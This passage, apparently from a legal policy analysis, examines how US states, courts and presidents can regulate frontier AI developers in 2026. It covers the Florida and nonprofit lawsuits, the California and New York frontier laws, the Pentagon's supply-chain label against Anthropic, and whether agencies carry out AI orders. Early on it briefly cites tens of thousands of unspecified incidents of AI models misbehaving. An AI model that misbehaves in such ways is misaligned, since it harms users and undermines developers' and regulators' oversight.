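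In 2026 some plaintiffs asked judges to prevent harm rather than award compensation for it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September, after the parties contested which court should hear it. Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that he cited tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had misbehaved. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry.

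The motion requires one state judge to make difficult decisions. Most of the incidents investigated by then had caused no known harm outside the companies, and OpenAI had already announced a pause in training its most capable models. If the judge granted the motion, he or she would also have to decide when OpenAI had become safe enough to continue, with no testing staff to help. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, considers the suit important whether or not Florida wins, because other plaintiffs can copy it and lawmakers can see which problems may need a statute.

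Public Citizen and other nonprofits went further on November 12, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco to halt development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Those statements are embarrassing, but a general warning about a technology does not show that any particular company has broken the law.

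Chatbot subscribers had already sued in September for nearly the opposite reason, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division had made an illegal agreement and citing their leaders' public support for slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law. The subscribers would have a stronger case if the companies privately agreed to delay their models. Under the White House accord, the developers will meet to set safety standards, so their lawyers will have to watch what they agree to there.

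One court could order developers to stop while another makes them pay damages for agreeing to slow down. Congress could resolve the conflict by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, but judges can only apply existing statutes.

### What California and New York require

State frontier laws come closest to filling the gap that the FTC and FDA leave, because they impose duties on developers before a model becomes a product. California enacted the first of these laws after an earlier attempt failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safeguards before training began, and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting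 accidents. They expected accident reports to show which problems existing regulators could already handle and where the state needed new powers.

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require outside audits, which would be the main way to verify compliance.

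New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
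| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law lets officials block a release. The penalties are small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer subject to the full duties. The published frameworks may matter more than the fines. If a company publicly describes a safeguard and then skips it, the FTC or a state attorney general can call the description deceptive, and an injured plaintiff can use it as evidence of what reasonable care required. A developer can limit this exposure by writing a vague framework.

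### Which states legislate

States had enacted one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which also found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI. Earlier research cited in the paper found that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may not be the cause, because a state already interested in regulating AI is more likely to create one. Committees in 18 states had published reports, which discussed benefits more than risks and often treated risks briefly.

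Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, looked for the conditions behind this activity. They collected 385 bills, with at least one from every state, and compared each state's age structure, income, poverty, governor's party and voting patterns. They then searched for combinations of conditions that the active states shared. Two stood out: a younger population with Democratic-leaning voters, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations.

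Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and administrative skill to govern AI, while others have the means but oppose regulation. This is plausible, but the number of bills introduced is a weak measure of policy, because legislators can introduce bills that have no chance of passing. The findings also apply only loosely to frontier models, since most state bills concern matters such as deepfakes and automated decisions. Denford and colleagues associate conservative politics with inactivity, yet Florida, a conservative state, brought one of the most aggressive lawsuits against OpenAI.

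A rule in one large state can change a frontier developer's conduct everywhere, because a company will not usually train one model for California and another for Ohio. State law is therefore more effective than one would expect from the small number of frontier statutes, but Frazier objects that people in other states never voted for the rule.

### Do state rules conflict?

The frontier AI laws of California and New York are so far weak evidence of the patchwork of 50 different laws that developers often warn about. A company can meet both states' reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, and it can base both frameworks on the same document. The extra cost is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

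Rules on how companies use AI could conflict more seriously. Colorado could require a company to prevent discriminatory results while the FTC treats the changes the company makes to comply as deception. Disclosing those changes clearly may satisfy both, but the company cannot be certain until a court rules. States could also adopt incompatible tests for the same model, or define a reportable incident so differently that a developer needs a separate reporting system for each state.

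The Constitution limits state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place an excessive burden on interstate trade. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on the treatment of pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. That decision makes it harder to defeat a state AI law merely because its costs fall on out-of-state companies.

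## What a president can lawfully require of AI developers

Courts would have to judge any rule a president imposed on AI developers without a new statute. If existing law already lets a president demand test results or block the release of a dangerous model, gridlock in Congress matters less than it seems. If it doesn't, a president who wants strict rules will need Congress, however capable the agencies are.

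### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief rather than on a particular statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Robert Jackson voted with the majority but wrote a separate opinion, which judges now rely on more than the main one. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

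1. If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate.
2. If Congress has been silent, the president has only the powers the Constitution gives directly. Some of these overlap with the powers of Congress in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. If Congress has opposed the action, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". The president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the control of Congress.

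In 1947 Congress considered letting presidents seize plants during labor disputes but chose other methods, so Jackson put Truman's order in the last group.

The Constitution gives the president command of the armed forces and a leading role in foreign affairs, but no general power to regulate American companies. Most of the legal argument over AI is therefore about how broadly existing statutes can be read.

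### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform them before their other work. The president may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose. A president could probably use these powers to make a developer serve the military ahead of its other customers, or to reserve computing time for government work.

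In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions on their use. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject such an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without limits. The government could have replied that the limits were only contract terms and the product was the same. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide the question.

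The Defense Production Act is a poor basis for keeping an AI model off the market. A president may not use its priority and allocation powers to control the general distribution of a material unless the material is scarce and essential to national defense. Congress wrote these powers to get goods to the government, while a ban on release would keep a product from buyers.

Biden's 2023 order used a different part of the act, the survey power. This lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. Commerce had long used this power to survey particular industries, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule that would require AI developers to report every quarter.

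Critics objected that requiring regular reports on safety tests went beyond studying the industry and amounted to regulating it. Commerce reasonably answered that the military and its suppliers were likely to use these models, so officials needed to know whether the models were reliable and safe from attack. That argument supports requiring reports on training plans and security measures, but it is weaker for test results that have little to do with defense. Trump revoked the order before any court decided the question.

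Most of the act is also temporary. Congress has renewed it dozens of times, and a reporting duty based on it would lapse if Congress stopped.

### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. That power could cover a Chinese company's investment in an American developer, or an American cloud company's sale of computing time to a foreign laboratory.

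Biden used the act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. The resulting Treasury rule barred Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In January 2024, Commerce also proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

The act requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest, so it is hard to use against an American company that releases a model to Americans. A government lawyer might cite foreign investors in the company or Chinese attempts to steal its model, but those facts would be better grounds for blocking an investment or requiring stronger security than for stopping a release.

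Congress also barred presidents from using the act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Federal courts relied on this exception to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, according to *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026). Congress then passed a statute aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, which the Supreme Court upheld. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also informational materials, and perhaps that published model weights are too.

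### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 fits frontier models much better. Under the act, the president "shall control" the export of American goods, software and technology for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The act also covers some transfers inside the United States, which is why the June 2026 letter could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff.

Congress passed the act so that presidents would no longer have to declare emergencies to keep export controls in force. As Del Terzo explains, they had done so for 17 years, after the previous export law expired in 2001. Congress also exempted decisions under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer cannot easily sue on the ordinary ground that an agency acted arbitrarily. It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what the export act allows.

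The Biden administration used the act to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2025 it also required licenses to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a rule the Trump administration soon dropped.

A developer has at least three ways to challenge such controls:

- Serving American customers in the United States is not an export. A company could in theory check its users' citizenship and continue at home, though a developer with millions of users and many foreign engineers might find it easier to shut the model down.
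- When a foreigner uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the customer receives only answers. Commerce has said in advisory opinions since 2009 that renting out computing power or software in this way is generally not an export of the software.
- Commerce's regulations exclude most published software and technology, so a company that lets anyone download its model may escape them. This has the odd result that officials have more control over a model on a guarded server than over one that nobody can recall.

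Commerce could rewrite the regulations behind the second and third arguments, but courts would then have to decide whether the new versions fit the statute.

Del Terzo raises the broader problem that Congress holds the power to regulate foreign trade. A president has no independent power to stop a private company from selling civilian products abroad, so the act must clearly authorize any sweeping new control on those sales. The government is in a stronger position when a technology has a military use, because the president commands the armed forces. A model that excels at breaking into computer networks is probably closer to a military technology than most civilian software is.

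### Buying power and the dispute over Claude

A 1949 law lets presidents set policies to make government purchasing economical and efficient. Biden relied on it in 2021 to require that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, but several courts blocked the requirement, partly because it had too little to do with purchasing. A requirement that government-purchased AI be secure should be much easier to defend.

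Other laws let officials exclude a supplier that threatens the security of government systems. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic in March 2026. The facts below come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which describes most of them as undisputed.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce these limits through the software or see how the military used its models.

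In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, because its testing suggested that Claude was not reliable enough for the uses they barred. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

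Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth had already signed the formal paperwork when the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei on March 4 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

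Anthropic had to sue in two courts because, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, Congress sends challenges under the broader of the two laws directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The two courts reached very different results:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
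| Law | A Pentagon law on national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterward was enough |
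| Result | Lin set the label aside | The label stands |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" to mean hidden attacks, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

The D.C. Circuit took the worry about future versions more seriously. The majority found that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new model, and the Pentagon needs new models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in the law among words such as "sabotage". In her view, the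 law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's reading makes sense for a hidden flaw, which can be dangerous whatever the supplier intended, but it is less convincing for a limit that both sides had discussed for months. If any developer that trains its models to refuse certain requests can be labeled a supply chain risk, officials can threaten almost every developer with that label.

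The two courts reached different results, but both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The government conceded in Lin's court that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

Relying on *Youngstown*, Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to make every agency stop using its products, but Lin found that it had not shown this. She still ruled against most of the agencies that carried out the order, because the order was retaliation for speech and gave Anthropic no hearing. A president may have wide power over what the government buys and still lose in court for using that power as punishment.

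On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

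The Pentagon was trying to make a developer remove safety limits. A president who wanted developers to add limits could use the same legal tools, but only against companies that want government business.

### How judges now read old statutes

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a 40-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they preferred another. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's expertise persuasive.

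*Loper Bright* makes it riskier for Commerce to stretch the word "export" to cover a foreigner's conversation with a chatbot. The ruling matters less under the Defense Production Act, in which Congress explicitly left many judgments to the president, because it requires courts to respect that kind of delegation as long as the president stays within its limits.

The major questions doctrine is a greater obstacle to an ambitious president. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. A year later, the Court used it against Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. The justices are most suspicious when officials find a large new power in an old statute, especially if Congress has repeatedly declined to grant that power.

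The limits of the doctrine became less clear in February 2026, when the Court decided *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used the 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Six justices ruled that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them, but Del Terzo shows that they did not agree on why:

| Justices | Did the law authorize the tariffs? | Reasoning |
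|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Major questions doctrine |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Ordinary reading of the statute |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The text was clear, and the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs |

Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also disagreed about the doctrine itself. Gorsuch thinks it protects the powers the Constitution gives Congress, so it applies with less force where the president has independent authority. Barrett regards it as part of reading a statute in context, so history and past practice can help show what Congress authorized. For example, the government's long record of controlling exports of encryption software would help it defend controls on exporting AI models, but would be of little help in defending a rule on releasing models domestically.

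The Court sided with the president four months later in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ruling six to three that he could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without the reasons Congress had required. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the Court overruled a 1935 precedent protecting such officials. The Federal Reserve is probably an exception. On the same day, the Court left a Fed governor in office while her lawsuit continued, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026).

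*Slaughter* gives presidents more control over the officials who enforce the law without expanding those officials' legal powers. A president can now more easily push the FTC to investigate an AI developer, though the commission must still prove deception or unfairness. The White House may also influence which companies the FTC pursues, and Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more widely when the presidency changes hands.

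The decision also limits what Democrats can put in an AI bill in 2027. If they create a commission to license frontier models, they cannot stop Trump from firing its members. They could let injured people sue developers directly, or give some advisory work to a congressional agency.

Gorsuch worried that the ruling leaves presidents in control of agencies that already make rules and decide cases. He urged the Court to use the major questions doctrine and similar doctrines to return those powers to Congress and the courts. If enough justices agree, presidents will have more control over agencies, but the agencies will have less power.

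### A ban on releasing models without approval

A president who barred companies from releasing frontier models until CAISI had tested and approved them would go far beyond what Biden or Trump ordered. Biden's order only required reports, and Trump's June 2026 order made testing voluntary.

The government's lawyers would probably base the order on export controls. Commerce could require a license before foreigners use any model with advanced hacking abilities, and grant licenses only to models that pass CAISI's tests. Because nearly every major release reaches foreigners, developers would in practice need approval to release such models. The government could claim the strongest position under *Youngstown*, since Congress has told the president to control exports.

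The lawyers would also stress the danger. A model that can break into power grids has an obvious military use, and the break-ins developers disclosed in 2026 showed the risk is real. Judges are reluctant to overrule the executive branch on such matters. The D.C. Circuit refused in April 2026 to suspend the Pentagon's label and was wary of "judicial management of how, and through whom," the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

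A developer's best reply is that this order is really about domestic safety. The developer could offer to serve only Americans and ask why it still needed an export license. If the government still required one, it would have to show that Congress had authorized it to license a domestic product, and none of the statutes above clearly does so. Truman lost the steel seizure case even though he had a war and a plausible claim of urgent need.

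The developer would also argue that the order raises a major question because it would control some of the most valuable products in the economy, it would use a trade law in a new way, and Congress has considered binding rules for years without passing them. The 2020 AI law made NIST's framework for AI risks voluntary, which makes it harder to argue that Congress had already approved licensing. It doesn't prove that Congress opposed mandatory rules, since a voluntary framework can exist alongside them.

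*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports requiring approval for dangerous models but concludes that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress must pass a new law first. Mark and Scher's conclusion carries extra weight because it goes against what they would like to be true. If the justices followed their reasoning in the tariff case, six would probably doubt the president's authority over domestic model releases. The other three, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, might accept it if they saw the order as a matter of foreign affairs and national security.

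### Is releasing a model speech?

A developer could also argue that the order violates the First Amendment. Courts are particularly hostile to prior restraints, in which the government blocks expression before it occurs. The argument depends on whether releasing a model counts as expression.

The closest precedent is Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to export rules that required a license to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the decision is not binding.

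Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Mark and Scher also think the amendment protects text that people use a model to write. A developer would therefore do better to argue that the order keeps its customers from speaking and receiving information, though it would have to explain why those customers could not use an older model instead.

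The government's best argument is that it objects to what a model can do, not to the ideas it expresses. Testing whether a model can break into a network, for example, has little to do with opinions. The Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in January 2025 when it upheld the TikTok law, even though the app had 170 million American users. But Congress had passed that law after long consideration, and judges may defer less to a president acting alone.

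Trump has already ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his standard of ideological neutrality. An official with power to approve every model could delay one because it gave unflattering answers about the president, then cite a technical reason for the delay. A developer would have a much stronger free speech case against an order that let officials consider anything they liked than against one limited to hacking tests.

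In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required licensing officials to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval system could survive a legal challenge if it followed similar rules. They think a law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

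A developer probably also has a right to see the evidence and respond before the government blocks its product, except in a real emergency. The FRONTIER Act's procedures would be easier to defend on this point than the June 2026 letter.

### Which orders would probably survive

A president can probably require developers to report on their most powerful models, provided the information requested concerns national defense and the Defense Production Act is in force. Controls on exporting the weights of a model with advanced hacking abilities also have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A general ban on releasing frontier models to Americans without approval would probably require a new statute, mainly because no existing law clearly allows it.

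Orders between these are less clearly lawful. A president might, for example, delay the release of one model for 30 days after a classified test revealed a serious danger. Such an order would affect less of the economy than permanent licensing, and judges would be reluctant to risk being wrong about the test. But even a short delay needs a legal basis, and the government would have to explain how concerns about exports justified keeping the model from American customers.

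An unlawful order can also achieve its purpose before a court stops it. Anthropic won a temporary court order in California 17 days after it sued the Pentagon, but waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit to rule on the other label. By the time a court rules, a developer may have replaced the model in dispute with a newer one.

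## Whether AI orders are carried out, obeyed and kept

An AI order that would survive a court challenge can still achieve little if agencies do not carry it out, companies break the promises that go with it, or a president soon revokes it. Most of the evidence on these points comes from what agencies and companies chose to publish.

### The orders of 2019 and 2020

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined Trump's first two AI orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020, a statute on how agencies use AI. They divided the three texts into 45 requirements, then searched in October and November 2022 for public evidence that agencies had met each one. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

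| | Met | Not met | No conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 16% | 58% |

The paper's table appears to have two column headings swapped, so these figures come from its text. Agencies may have done some of the unconfirmed work without publishing it, so 27 percent is a minimum.

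Officials complied least with the statute, missing all four deadlines Congress set in it, including those for guidance on buying AI and for a new federal job category for AI specialists. Four deadlines are too few to show that agencies take statutes less seriously than orders, but the misses count against the hope that agencies will comply because a requirement comes from Congress rather than a president.

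Some delays started at the White House, where the budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late. Agencies with regulatory powers then had until May 2021 to publish plans for applying it, but by November 2022 only five of the 41 that Lawrence and colleagues examined had done so. The figure of 41 is an estimate, because the guidance did not name the agencies that had to write a plan. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four planned regulatory actions.

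The yearly lists of AI uses were also patchy. Of 220 agencies that may have had to publish one, 168 had not. Some of them may have had no AI to report, and the instructions did not make clear whether they still had to file. But among the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 62 percent had published no list. Even NIST's list contained no uses.

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of experts, staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. They cite an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent who went into industry. That shortage would matter a great deal to an office testing frontier models, but it explains a missing list less well, because an agency can compile one without PhDs. Vague instructions and a lack of committed leaders probably mattered more there.

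### Biden's order and its deadlines

Agencies did better with Executive Order 14110. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI tracked its 150 requirements. After 90 days, they could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks that the White House listed as complete (*Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*). After 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69, while another 11 were in progress and the remaining nine had no conclusive evidence (*Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*). GAO checked 13 management tasks due in March 2024 and found all complete by June, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

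The task that mattered most for frontier developers is harder to assess. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their most powerful models. Stanford HAI still marked the task "in progress" that June, because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to report. A rule to make the reports routine was still only a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

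A follow-up study, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), found that 86 percent of 35 large agencies had published a plan for complying with Biden's rules on their own use of AI or had declared that they used no AI. Only 12 percent of agencies had published the plans required under the 2019 order. The two percentages cover different groups of agencies, but the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain.

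The White House pushed harder the second time and set clearer deadlines. Biden's hiring drive for AI specialists was still falling short, so new staff cannot account for most of the improvement. This counts against the strongest form of the state capacity argument, that orders fail whatever a president does. But the tasks were also fairly easy. About 89 percent of the chief AI officers named by agencies already had another job. About 65 percent of agencies requested no money specifically for AI. Excluding a far larger request from the Defense Department, the rest asked for an average of $270,000 to run the officer's office. Only nine of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans explained how their safeguards for generative AI would work.

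### The deadlines of June 2026

Outsiders have much less evidence about the June 2026 order. In *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Morgan Lewis expected the order's immediate effect to depend mainly on agencies' next steps, such as writing cybersecurity guidance, hiring specialists and designing the tests.

The tasks with 30-day deadlines, including the clearinghouse for software flaws, were due on July 2. According to NDTV, the White House launched Gold Eagle that month to coordinate reports of software flaws across agencies. Gold Eagle closely resembles the clearinghouse and may be the same project.

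The tasks with 60-day deadlines were due on August 1. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some version of the classified hacking benchmarks probably exists too, because officials need a test to decide which models the framework covers.

An error in that test could go unnoticed even inside the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that no outside expert checks the result. It adds that the government has published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a hacking test, since attackers could learn from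 them, but that reason does not apply to the rules for choosing partners, which could give some companies a commercial advantage.

Trump's AI Action Plan is easier to track because its recommendations are public. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the government had made some progress on most of the 103 recommendations a year after the plan's release, but had not yet produced concrete results on infrastructure, energy, purchasing and exports. "Progress" is a low bar, since much of the early activity was asking the public for information.

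A president's direct instruction also does not always determine what agencies do. In February 2026 Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Two months later the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report cited in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Anthropic had won a temporary court order by then, so the NSA may not have been disobeying Trump. Its use of the model still suggests that agencies will look for ways to keep a tool they badly want.

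### CAISI as a test of capacity

CAISI is the best single test of whether the government can oversee frontier models. Commerce set it up in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, without a statute of its own, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Committee approval has no legal effect by itself.

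The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute makes a useful comparison, because it also began in November 2023 and also tests models by agreement with their developers. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British figure at around $80 million. Trahan's office gave CAISI's funding as $15 million, which would still be less than a fifth. The British institute reported having more than 100 technical staff in 2025. If an American specialist costs $300,000 a year including benefits and office space, CAISI could pay for

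$10 million ÷ $300,000 ≈ 33 people,

with nothing left for computers. Commerce can borrow staff and machines from other agencies, and in November 2024 the institute set up a task force for that kind of cooperation on national security tests (NIST (2024) describes it as a government-wide effort). But borrowed staff still answer to their own agencies, which may need them back in an emergency.

CAISI has better access to models than one would expect from its budget. Since the May 2026 agreements, described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it has been able to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which develop most of the leading American models. Meta signed the September 2026 accord but is not one of these companies.

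In late 2024 it also tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute and published the results. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. During the export-control dispute of June 2026, its researchers examined the safeguards on Anthropic's restricted models. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic announced that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in that verdict, but the episode at least suggests that a small federal team could test a frontier model within days or weeks.

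The public can no longer check such claims against CAISI's reports. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. Republican Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). He supported the NSA's new role but argued that published tests help outside researchers and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

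CAISI's leadership was unstable too. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, then replaced him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics or industry pressure shape its findings, while supporters hope it will bring the center more influence and money.

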